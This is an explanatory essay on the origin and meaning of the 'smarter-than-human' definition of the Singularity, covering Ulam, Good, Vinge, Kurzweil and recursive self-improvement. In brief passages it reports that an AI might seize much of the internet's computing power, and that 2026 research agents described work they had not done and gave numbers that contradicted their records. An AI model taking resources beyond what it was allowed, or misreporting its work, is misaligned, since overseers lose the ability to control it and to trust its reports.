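# "What is the Singularity?": the Singularity Institute's introductory essay and its smarter-than-human definition

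## What is the essay, and where did its definition come from?

*What is the Singularity?* is a short introductory essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI). The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had helped found, put it on its website in October 2002. The essay opens by defining the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". On this definition, the Singularity is a single event in which people use technology to produce a mind that thinks better than any human can, rather than one that only thinks faster. Other writers, most famously the inventor Ray Kurzweil, use the word for accelerating change, the view that technology as a whole advances at an ever faster rate.

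The definition does not specify how smarter-than-human intelligence must be created. Yudkowsky writes that AI is the route people mention most, but he lists four others: direct links between brains and computers, biological augmentation of the brain, genetic engineering, and scanning a brain in enough detail for a computer to run a copy of it. He expects some of these to arrive long before others, but they are independent, and any one of them would be enough once it passed some threshold of sophistication. An enhanced human who could outthink everyone before them would count as much as a machine would. The definition also sets no date and does not require the new mind to improve itself.

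Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its tax filings gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" is Yudkowsky's term for AI designed to be reliably benevolent. The essay's definition of the Singularity therefore comes from people who intended to bring it about. The following April, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the institute had become a public charity. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

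### The text and its date

In *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, posted to a mailing list on 1 October 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) said that the essay had just gone live. The essay and a companion piece, "Why Work Toward the Singularity", replaced an older page, "An Introduction to the Singularity", which the institute took offline. A blog reposted the whole essay on 21 November 2010, and the quotations come from that copy.

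The institute could have rewritten the page in the eight years between the two dates, but it probably changed little. The reposted text refers readers to "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a chapter that Yudkowsky circulated in draft in April 2002. It also gives current chip speeds as around 2 GHz and "still increasing exponentially", which was a fair description in 2002 but no longer was by the middle of the decade. In May 2004, Emerson (2004) reprinted the opening paragraph in the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, changing only the capital letter in "Singularity" to lowercase. This match covers only the opening paragraph, which contains the definition.

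The repost names no author, and the text uses an institutional "our" for the 2002 chapter. The attribution to Yudkowsky is based partly on the first sentence, which closely follows something he had already written, and partly on LessWrong Wiki's reading list *Singularity paper*, which lists the essay among his works. LessWrong is a discussion site that he started in 2009.

### The word before Vinge

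The essay's second paragraph gives a brief history of the term. Yudkowsky writes that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, coined it when he observed that our model of the world breaks down if we apply it to a future with minds smarter than ours, just as our physics breaks down at the center of a black hole. Vinge did make the black hole comparison, but he wasn't the first to use the term.

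After the mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of electronic computing, died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for other mathematicians. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race" past which human affairs could not continue in any familiar form. Both men knew the phrase "essential singularity" from mathematics, where it means a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it approaches no limit, not even infinity.

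The singularity Ulam describes is what ordinary progress reaches if it goes fast enough, and his sentence doesn't mention a mind better than a human one. He reports what the conversation "centered on" directly after quoting von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science, but he never quite attributes the phrase to von Neumann. Later writers have credited von Neumann with it, which is the natural reading.

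The idea of a smarter-than-human mind in this definition goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

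The word "singularity" does not occur in that passage, but the philosopher David Chalmers treats the explosion and the singularity as the same thing, and in *The Singularity* he credits Good with the basic argument. Yudkowsky's definition requires less than Good's. Good's machine must be far beyond the best human at everything, and the explosion requires a series of machines. Under the essay's definition, the Singularity happens as soon as the first smarter-than-human mind exists.

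### Vinge's singularity

Vinge linked the word "singularity" to the idea of a smarter-than-human mind. In a 2001 interview with *Locus* magazine, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he traced his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. It struck him there that if people ever built a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be different. He thought the result would be in some sense unknowable because the creative push would no longer come from humans.

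Vinge published the idea in January 1983 in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Part of his worry was professional, since the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers by ruling out realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, an author needed a nuclear war in the meantime to hold progress back enough that readers could still understand the world.

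Vinge returned to the problem in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987). He recalled that when he tried to extrapolate technology in the straightforward way, he found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Leggiere (1998) also picked out this remark in *True Names...And Other Dangers*, a short notice of the book. In the collection, Vinge describes the singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

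The fullest statement came ten years after *Omni*, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. There Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, began with the acceleration of technological progress, which he called the central feature of the century, and then named the cause of the coming break: technology was about to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He saw four ways this might happen:

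- Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent.
- Large networks might do so together with their users.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the user counted as superhuman.
- Biology might improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky's 2002 list of routes to smarter-than-human intelligence includes computers, human-computer interfaces and biology, as Vinge's did, but it omits computer networks and adds copying a human brain.

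Vinge quoted both Ulam's sentence and Good's definition in 1993, and said where he differed from each. He thought von Neumann appeared to be thinking of "normal progress". Vinge considered superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", and thought that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He thought Good had understood the runaway but had stopped short of its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which is better in some way that is hard to specify. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would reach a human insight.

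Vinge's essay already contains most of the institute's definition. It calls superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, and a few paragraphs later it uses the same phrase for the "intellectual runaway". Vinge seems to have regarded the smarter mind and the runaway as parts of the same thing. Yudkowsky kept the smarter mind as the definition and moved the runaway into the list of things likely to follow.

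Yudkowsky is right that Vinge made the black hole comparison, but it appears in the 1983 *Omni* piece, not in the 1993 essay, the obvious place to look. Yudkowsky's sentence also combines ideas from different texts. In 1983 the black hole stood for a place nobody can see into, and the talk of failing models came later. "Coined" is too strong, since Ulam had put the word into print in 1958, as Vinge himself pointed out, but Vinge can claim the meaning. In the *Locus* interview, Vinge said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing", because in his own view the fundamental reason for a singularity is that technology creates something smarter than human.

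### How Yudkowsky took it up

Yudkowsky had written nearly the same sentence as the essay's first before October 2002. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), released on 1 January 2000, set out a program for bringing the Singularity about. Version 1.0.10, last modified in April 2001, explains the Singularity as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence", which differs from the institute's wording only by the word "a".

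The plan was to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human, redesigns itself, and uses the improvement to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky wanted this done by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Those dates were his guess at the deadline for getting there before nanotechnological weapons could wipe out humanity, not the dates he thought most likely. He proposed that a nonprofit, a "Singularity Institute", pay for the first prototype. According to a note later added at the top, much of the document became obsolete once the institute existed.

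*The Plan to Singularity* gives two definitions of the Singularity. The first, which Yudkowsky calls "the old definition", is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The second, meant as a goal for "Singularitarians" (the people who wanted to make the Singularity happen), is the existence of at least one such mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. The 2002 essay uses only the old definition, which a reader could accept without sharing anyone's hopes for the outcome.

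By early 2000 Yudkowsky thought the old definition needed defending. Michael Swaine, a columnist for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, had described the Singularity as the rapid pace of change, with graphs of processing power shooting upward and predictions failing as a result. Yudkowsky's reply, a short history of how the word's meaning had drifted, appeared in the March 2000 issue, and he later reposted it to a mailing list in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

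He wrote that the word "singularity" first referred to a mathematical function going to infinity. Physicists used it for the center of a black hole, and Vinge borrowed it from them for the point where our understanding of the future fails. Other people then tried to work out when that point would come. The most famous date, 2035, came from comparing Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistor counts on chips, with an estimate of the brain's processing power. Others projected when engineers would be able to work at the scale of single atoms, or when life expectancy would start to rise by more than a year per year.

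Meanwhile some people, including Yudkowsky, were asking what would happen afterward, and speculated half-seriously about infinity. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and the researchers responsible are themselves programs running on those computers. After one doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), so in theory computing speed would become infinite after four years.

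According to Yudkowsky, people then conflated dated graphs with infinite curves, until any futuristic graph that went to infinity could pass for the Singularity. His example was world population, which fits a hyperbola much better than an exponential. A hyperbola of this kind also reaches infinity at a fixed date, in this case 2029, but that has nothing to do with enhancing intelligence. The word had returned to its earlier mathematical sense of functions going to infinity, and he wanted it to refer again to the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of prediction.

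A 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in *Analog*, which the dictionary quotes, is independent evidence for the drift. A character in the story explains the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm us, and credits the idea to Vinge. So the acceleration reading was circulating under Vinge's name little more than six years after the *Omni* piece.

Yudkowsky (2002) was blunter in *Re: Hal Finney*, a mailing-list message sent on 20 March, six months before the essay went live. He told a correspondent that the Singularity simply is AI and IA (intelligence amplification, the enhancement of human minds) "by definition". He described the acceleration version as a later, "noncanonical mutant spinoff meme".

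This is a mostly fair reading of Vinge, but not a fair history of the word. The oldest use in the story, Ulam's, is about accelerating progress and contains no superhuman mind. It is twenty-five years older than Vinge's article, and the letter to *Dr. Dobb's* leaves it out, although Vinge had quoted it in 1993. The smarter-than-human definition did not come first, so if it is the better one, that must be because it picks out something more important than acceleration.

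## Why define the Singularity by smarter minds and not by faster change?

Yudkowsky defines the Singularity by smarter minds because he thinks a smarter mind would change the future in a way that faster progress would not. In *What is the Singularity?* he distinguishes three things a future mind might be: faster than a human, getting through the same thinking in less time; smarter, thinking better; or self-improving, able to redesign itself.

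He grants that these are linked. A smarter mind could more easily work out how to build fast brains or improve its own design. A mind that can read and rewrite its own source code already has a kind of smartness that humans lack, and it could use that access to speed itself up. Speed might also add to smartness, but only if the extra computing power goes to the processes underneath a mind's intelligence. Running the whole mind faster leaves it exactly as clever as before.

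Yudkowsky calls the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence "the key moment", because "it's this that makes the future genuinely unlike the past". One mind "significantly beyond the humanly possible level" would be enough for the Singularity, without a millionfold increase in speed or a long run of self-improvements. He expects further improvements to follow, but he doesn't think they make the first one less important.

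He models this on the difference between humans and chimpanzees. "Humans are not just bigger chimps; we are better chimps," he writes. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and its prefrontal area about six times as large. The gap between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved is far larger than those ratios, and it didn't require a thousandfold increase in processing speed.

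Yudkowsky also explains why people talk so much about speed. Anyone can compare the speeds of a neuron and a transistor, but nobody can say in much detail what a better mind would be like. He argues that this makes smarter minds harder to discuss, but not necessarily harder to build. He is probably right about why speed gets so much attention, but his definition then depends on a quality he can't describe. He accepts this and builds his main argument on it.

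### The prediction argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. People in the 15th century could not have predicted the 20th.
2. Human brains did not change in between, so ordinary progress by the same kind of mind was enough to defeat prediction.
3. The rise of modern humans, which Yudkowsky puts at a hundred thousand years ago, was a change in the minds themselves. It opened a far larger gap, because it made possible all later progress, including everything between the 15th century and the 20th. A gathering of apes could not have foreseen it, or understood it if someone had explained it to them.
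4. A smarter-than-human mind would be another change of this kind, so we should expect a gap like the one between apes and humans, not like the one between two centuries.

Yudkowsky writes that on the other side of such a gap we find "not failed predictions, but no predictions at all". He thinks people underrate the danger because, although many bad forecasts have taught them to distrust predictions a century ahead, the last real improvement in intelligence happened too long ago for them to have learned from it.

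The comparison with apes is the weak point. Apes could not have predicted human history, but they could not have predicted the next hundred thousand years of ape history either, because they don't make such forecasts. Humans do, and they can reason about what a smarter mind might want or be able to do. The inability of a creature without abstract thought to predict a smarter one doesn't show that every increase in intelligence is equally hard for less intelligent minds to foresee.

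The dates are a problem for Yudkowsky too. If modern intelligence is a hundred thousand years old, it existed for roughly ninety thousand years before anyone farmed. Better minds made the later transformation possible, but for most of that time the world changed slowly. To transform the world within decades, a new kind of mind would also need speed, the ability to improve itself, or a civilization ready to act on its ideas. Yudkowsky has to include these in his reasons for expecting an abrupt break, even though his definition can omit them.

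Under the essay's opening sentence, creating a mind slightly smarter than the smartest human who ever lived would count as the Singularity. The prediction argument works only if the mind is much smarter than that. The essay acknowledges this problem only near the end, with the word "significantly", and doesn't specify how much smarter is enough.

### Two definitions from 2001

Two prominent statements of the acceleration view appeared the year before the essay. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) defined the Singularity as "technological change so rapid and so profound" that it ruptures human history. He argues that technology, like biological evolution, uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up. Any particular technology eventually reaches its limits, but in his view another replaces it and the exponential trend continues.

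Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the 21st century would see about twenty thousand years of progress at the 2001 rate. The figure follows if the first decade runs at double the 2001 rate and each later decade doubles the rate again: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. He also thought the doubling time was shrinking. By his count, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

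Kurzweil's account includes smarter minds, but as a stage in the acceleration that he calls the Singularity. Just before the definition, he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who use their abilities to make themselves more intelligent still. He also denies that the curve has any real break, since growth stays finite throughout and only looks like a rupture to people with our present limitations.

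The futurist John Smart published his own introduction, also titled *What is the Singularity?*, in February 2001, about twenty months before Yudkowsky's. He placed the event 20 to 140 years ahead and defined it as the point at which the rate of technological change becomes "effectively instantaneous from the perspective of current biological humanity". He answered the objection that growth always meets limits by arguing that information processing keeps moving to new physical forms that need less space, energy and material.

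Kurzweil and Smart both rejected the idea that nobody can know anything about what comes after the Singularity. Kurzweil wrote that when he finished his first book in the 1980s, he had found it hard to see past the arrival of superior machine intelligence, but that after twenty years of thought he believed people could make meaningful statements about life beyond it. Smart mentioned the proposal that later events must be "future-incomprehensible" and added "though we disagree". He was less consistent, since he also wrote that biological humans could not meaningfully understand the coming world unless they made some transition to "transhumanity".

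The definitions lead to different answers in some simple cases. If ordinary humans and their unintelligent tools kept technology accelerating for a century, with new materials, medicines and machines arriving every week, that could be the Singularity by Smart's definition but not by Yudkowsky's. If a surgeon produced one person who could outthink everyone else alive, at a time when technology had otherwise stalled, Yudkowsky would count that as the Singularity, but there would be no accelerating change for Kurzweil or Smart to measure. Kurzweil and Smart would probably reply that neither case will happen, because rapid progress and smarter minds come together. If so, the choice of definition mainly affects whether a person watches for accelerating progress or for the first smarter-than-human mind.

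### Three schools

Yudkowsky treated the rival views more generously five years later, in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). He sorted the discussion into three positions and gave each a modest "core" claim and an ambitious "strong" one.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil, Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
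| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind | Knowing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds smarter than any human can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, and intelligence surges upward until it meets physical limits |

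He held that the core claims support each other. If each advance in technology speeds up the next, people will find ways to improve intelligence sooner than they expect. If those methods produce minds that can improve themselves, the future is more likely to differ in kind from the present.

The strong claims contradict one another. Anyone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending today's computing trends past the first smarter-than-human AI contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which is that nobody can predict that period. The forecaster also assumes that progress will stay on the old curve, but under the strong explosion claim, progress outpaces that curve once the minds doing the work run at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky doesn't spell it out, but the event horizon and explosion claims conflict just as directly, because a surge that continues until it meets physical limits is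 a forecast about the period after smarter minds exist.

*What is the Singularity?* combines ideas from two of these schools. Its reason for the definition comes from the event horizon school. The 2007 post includes, lightly reworded, the essay's remark that smarter minds would make a future different from one "filled with bigger and better gadgets" as part of that school's core claim. The essay's account of what happens next, with intelligence "closing the loop" on technology, appears in the post as the core of the intelligence explosion school.

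The two fit together only if Yudkowsky gives up the strong event horizon claim, which he comes close to making in places in the 2002 text. He writes that our ability to extrapolate "breaks down" at smarter-than-human intelligence, but he extrapolates past that point himself when he writes that the first such mind will find it easier to create still smarter ones.

### Moves and outcomes

The standard example of the argument for the strong event horizon claim comes from chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers could not play at that level, so they could not have known its moves in advance.

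They did know that it would try to win. Yudkowsky gave a human example of this in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can be confident that you will arrive, because you know where your friend is trying to go and trust your friend to get there.

LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the argument exact with a chess example. You play against Deep Blue and, at every turn, write down how likely you think it is to make each legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will make, you give each 5 percent. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. In any position, you have the same expectations about both players' next move, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a surprising move, you suspect the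 move has an advantage you missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue makes you expect to beat it sooner. So your beliefs about the outcome can't come only from your beliefs about the moves.

This is a good refutation of the claim that people can know nothing about a smarter mind, but it leaves open how much they can know. A commenter on the 2008 post pointed out that this kind of prediction isn't mysterious, since a thermostat set to 20°C lets you predict the temperature of a room without knowing when the heating will come on. That prediction works because you can read the setting, and in chess everyone knows what the players want. But the 2002 definition covers any smarter-than-human mind, whatever it wants. People who don't know what such a mind wants can't predict the outcome this way, just as a person who doesn't know where the driver is heading can't predict that the car will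 end up at the airport.

Chess is also a closed world. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but knows it won't knock over the board. Nobody can be that sure about a mind that acts in the wider world. Smarter minds therefore make the future hardest to predict when their goals are unknown and their options are open, which is a narrower and better supported claim than the one about the apes.

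### Is there one threshold?

The definition also assumes that every mind is either above or below a single line called "smarter than human". The AI systems of 2026 cast doubt on that assumption. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude, the company's AI model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after several independent checking programs accepted it.

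Systems of the same generation do much worse when nothing can check the answer for them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". Their main evidence is an experiment that all three helped run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work.

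The agents did all the engineering without human help. They proposed lines of research close to the ones the humans had chosen, but abandoned them based on small or artificial datasets. Their own automated reviews never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They left more than half of the model budget unspent. The human graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

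Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but later tests with other designs had similar results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that humans had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers on directions supplied by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

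A defender of the essay can answer that Yudkowsky meant a mind that is better overall, and this is surely the right reading. Deep Blue had beaten the best human chess player five years before the essay appeared, and Yudkowsky did not consider that the Singularity. He wrote of a better "guesser", one that would outdo humans at judging what to expect. The agents lacked something close to this ability when they dropped good ideas on bad evidence. On this reading, the systems of 2026 are not yet smarter than humans, even if they prove many conjectures.

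The reply saves the definition but makes it harder to tell which minds count as smarter than human. The essay gives no way to decide how much mathematical ability makes up for how much poor judgment. If a mind must beat humans at everything to count, the definition moves close to Good's much more demanding one, and AI could change the world a great deal before anything met it.

A mind could also meet the definition without the future changing much at first. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organizations than by what the systems can do. In medicine, for example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to look for ways to speed up the trials. A smarter mind might help with that too, but regulators would have to agree.

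## How are smarter minds supposed to produce still smarter ones?

Yudkowsky expects the first smarter-than-human mind to lead to others through a feedback loop. *What is the Singularity?* notes that all technology comes from intelligence but has so far done little to improve the brains behind it. If technology could improve intelligence, the improved minds could build better technology, use it to improve intelligence again, and so on. Good argued this for machines in 1965, and Yudkowsky extends it to enhanced humans.

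Yudkowsky gives three cases. The clearest is an AI that improves its own source code. Humans with brain-computer interfaces could also design the next generation of interfaces, or biologically augmented humans could work on an AI project, so that the loop starts with one technology and continues with another. He says the loop would run more slowly at first with humans. An interface needs surgery and testing, and a genetically engineered child needs about twenty years to grow into an engineer, so five rounds would take about a century.

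"What is the Singularity?" compares the start of the process to toppling the first domino in a chain, setting off an avalanche with a pebble, or nudging an object balanced on its tip. It also compares it to the first self-replicating chemical, which gave rise to life on Earth. These comparisons explain how one invention could have enormous consequences, but they assume that each improvement in intelligence would be enough to reach the next, and nobody knows whether that is true. A self-sustaining process can also be very slow. Life took around three billion years to get from the first replicators to animals.

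### Speed, size and genes

The essay argues that human brains are far from the best that physics allows. The fastest neurons carry signals at 150 meters per second, while light travels at 300,000,000 meters per second, two million times as fast. Most neurons can fire no more than 200 times a second, while the clock in a 2002 computer chip ticked about 2 billion times a second, ten million times as often. Yudkowsky concludes that it should be physically possible to speed up thinking at least a millionfold.

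Yudkowsky's figure of "under twenty-two hours" is correct. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human would do a year of thinking in 31.6 seconds. Socrates died in 399 BC, 2,400 years before the essay appeared, and 2,400 × 31.6 seconds is about 21 hours. Counting from his birth some seventy years earlier still gives less than twenty-two hours.

The signal speeds are useful evidence about what is possible. In the millisecond that a fast nerve impulse needs to cross a 15-centimeter brain, light travels 300 kilometers, so a machine could be much larger than a brain and still coordinate its parts as quickly. The firing rates are a weaker guide, because a chip in 2002 carried out a few instructions per clock tick, whereas billions of neurons work at the same time. The essay estimates that the brain has a hundred trillion connections between neurons.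 If each one carried 200 signals a second, the total would be 20 quadrillion a second, which exceeds the chip's tick rate by a factor of ten million, the same factor by which the tick rate exceeds a single neuron's firing rate.

Yudkowsky grants that the brain had far more raw computing power than the computers of 2002, but he expected exponential growth to close the gap. Clock speeds soon stopped growing exponentially because faster clocks made chips too hot, so manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead. If clock speeds had doubled every two years from 2002, chips would now run at about 8,000 GHz, but the fastest desktop chips run at about 6 GHz. This shows how quickly one of the argument's exponential trends ended, but it doesn't refute the argument, because total computing power kept growing by other means.

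The essay also claims that an AI would have the advantage of being able to expand onto more computers, whereas people can't add neurons to their brains. Yudkowsky criticizes forecasters who assume that the first human-level AI would have to wait a few years for chips to make it two or four times faster. He suggests that such an AI might buy, rent or take over much of the computing power on the internet, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times what it started with.

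The AI laboratory Google DeepMind took this idea further in a June 2026 report, *From AGI to ASI*. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese article on the report, its researchers imagine 1,000 copies of a human-level AI, increasing tenfold each year to reach 100 million after five years. The researchers would call these copies a superintelligence if they shared what they knew and thought a hundred times faster than people, even if no single copy was smarter than a human. It isn't clear that the copies would meet Yudkowsky's definition. Speed alone isn't enough for him, so they would qualify only if together they amounted to one better mind.

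The last figure concerns how much new design a smarter mind would need. Yudkowsky says human and chimpanzee DNA are 98.4 percent similar and the human genome is 3 billion base pairs long. The 1.6 percent that differs is 48 million base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters, so it takes two bits to record, for a total of 96 million bits, or 12 million bytes. That is about as much data as a few phone photos. Yudkowsky says turning a chimpanzee into a human would take at most this much extra "software".

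The figure covers the changed letters but not their places in the genome, so it isn't quite a maximum. If the changes were scattered at random, listing their positions would take about another 44 million bytes, but many of the differences have nothing to do with the brain. Either way the amount is small, which suggests that a large gain in intelligence needn't require a huge amount of new design. But small designs can be hard to find. A ten-digit code fits in a few bytes, and guessing it could take ten billion tries. By the essay's count, natural selection took about five million years to produce the human brain.

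### Does each improvement make the next one harder?

"What is the Singularity?" says that smarter minds "will be more effective at building still smarter minds". A smarter mind should be better at designing minds, but the problem may also get harder, because designers tend to find the easy improvements first. If the difficulty rises faster than the ability, the cycle of improvement could still stop, even if the essay's claim is true.

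Suppose a mind scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, and its first improvement adds 10 points. What happens next depends on how each gain compares with the one before:

| Size of each gain | Score after 10 steps | Score after 50 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous gain | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 10 percent smaller | 165 | 199 | 200 |
| The same | 200 | 600 | None |
| 10 percent larger | 259 | 11,739 | None |

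When the gains shrink by a fixed ratio, their total approaches the first gain divided by one minus the ratio. With a first gain of 10 points and a ratio of 0.9, the total stays below 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 points, however many steps the mind takes. Raising the ratio slightly, from 0.9 to 1.1, lets the mind multiply its score more than a hundredfold in 50 steps instead of never quite doubling it.

The time each improvement takes also matters. If the first takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the last, ten steps take 1,023 years, so even growing gains would hardly amount to an explosion. If the mind that started at 100 was as smart as the smartest human, even the progress in the top row, which nearly stops after a few steps, would meet the essay's definition of the Singularity.

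Chalmers sets out the conditions for a runaway increase in intelligence more carefully than the essay does. To get from human-level AI to something smarter, people must have built the AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably qualify. Ordinary reproduction also makes human-level minds, but people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer has the same problem, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no smarter. This counts against one of the essay's routes to smarter minds, although Chalmers thinks fast copies, or large groups of them, could help people find another route.

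The later steps require design ability to keep pace with intelligence. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, as when a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain and then 2.5 percent. He still finds it plausible that the gains will keep up. He also warns that the answer depends on the scale, because a series of improvements that grows without limit on one measure of intelligence can level off on another. The scores in the table also depend on the scale used.

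Some critics argue instead that improvement will run into limits. Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot handheld computer and later turned to brain research, argued in 2008 that a computer able to design faster computers would speed up progress only for a while, because there are limits to how big and fast computers can be. Self-designing machines would reach the same limits as human engineers, just sooner. A more general version of this argument comes from physics. Since nothing travels faster than light, the amount of matter a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually exceeds any cubic growth. Growth in intelligence must therefore eventually level off, following an S-shaped curve.

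This rules out infinite intelligence, but the essay's argument doesn't depend on it. If each generation of AI were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, AI would be a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations, and improvement could level off after that. Hawkins's argument would be a problem for Yudkowsky only if the limits were close to the human level. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach those limits.

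### Yudkowsky's nuclear pile

Eleven years after the essay, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the size of the gains as an open problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked what returns a mind gets on "cognitive reinvestment", or using its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then do more thinking.

He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom gives off more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. As with the ratio in the table, the reaction dies down if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down 28 minutes later. Those 14 doublings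 multiplied the count by about 16,000.

The neutron count grew so slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this beforehand because he understood uranium. Yudkowsky writes that nobody understands thinking well enough to make a similar calculation for AI.

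He describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1, because each modest gain in performance takes an exponential increase in computing power. If a million units of work produced 6 units of improvement (the logarithm of a million), putting those 6 units back in would raise the total by less than three millionths of a unit. Millions of minds as good as von Neumann's would then achieve little more than one. This is nearly the opposite of what the DeepMind researchers expect from their 100 million copies. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1, and an AI improves itself quickly without waiting for new chip factories.

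Yudkowsky favors the explosion, partly because of human evolution. The 2002 essay argued that evolution didn't find smarter brains harder and harder to produce. The 2013 version adds that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified", but says a fuller analysis leads to roughly the same conclusion. He also argues that judging by economic history underestimates what AI could do, because humans could never use the gains from farming or science to get larger brains or faster neurons.

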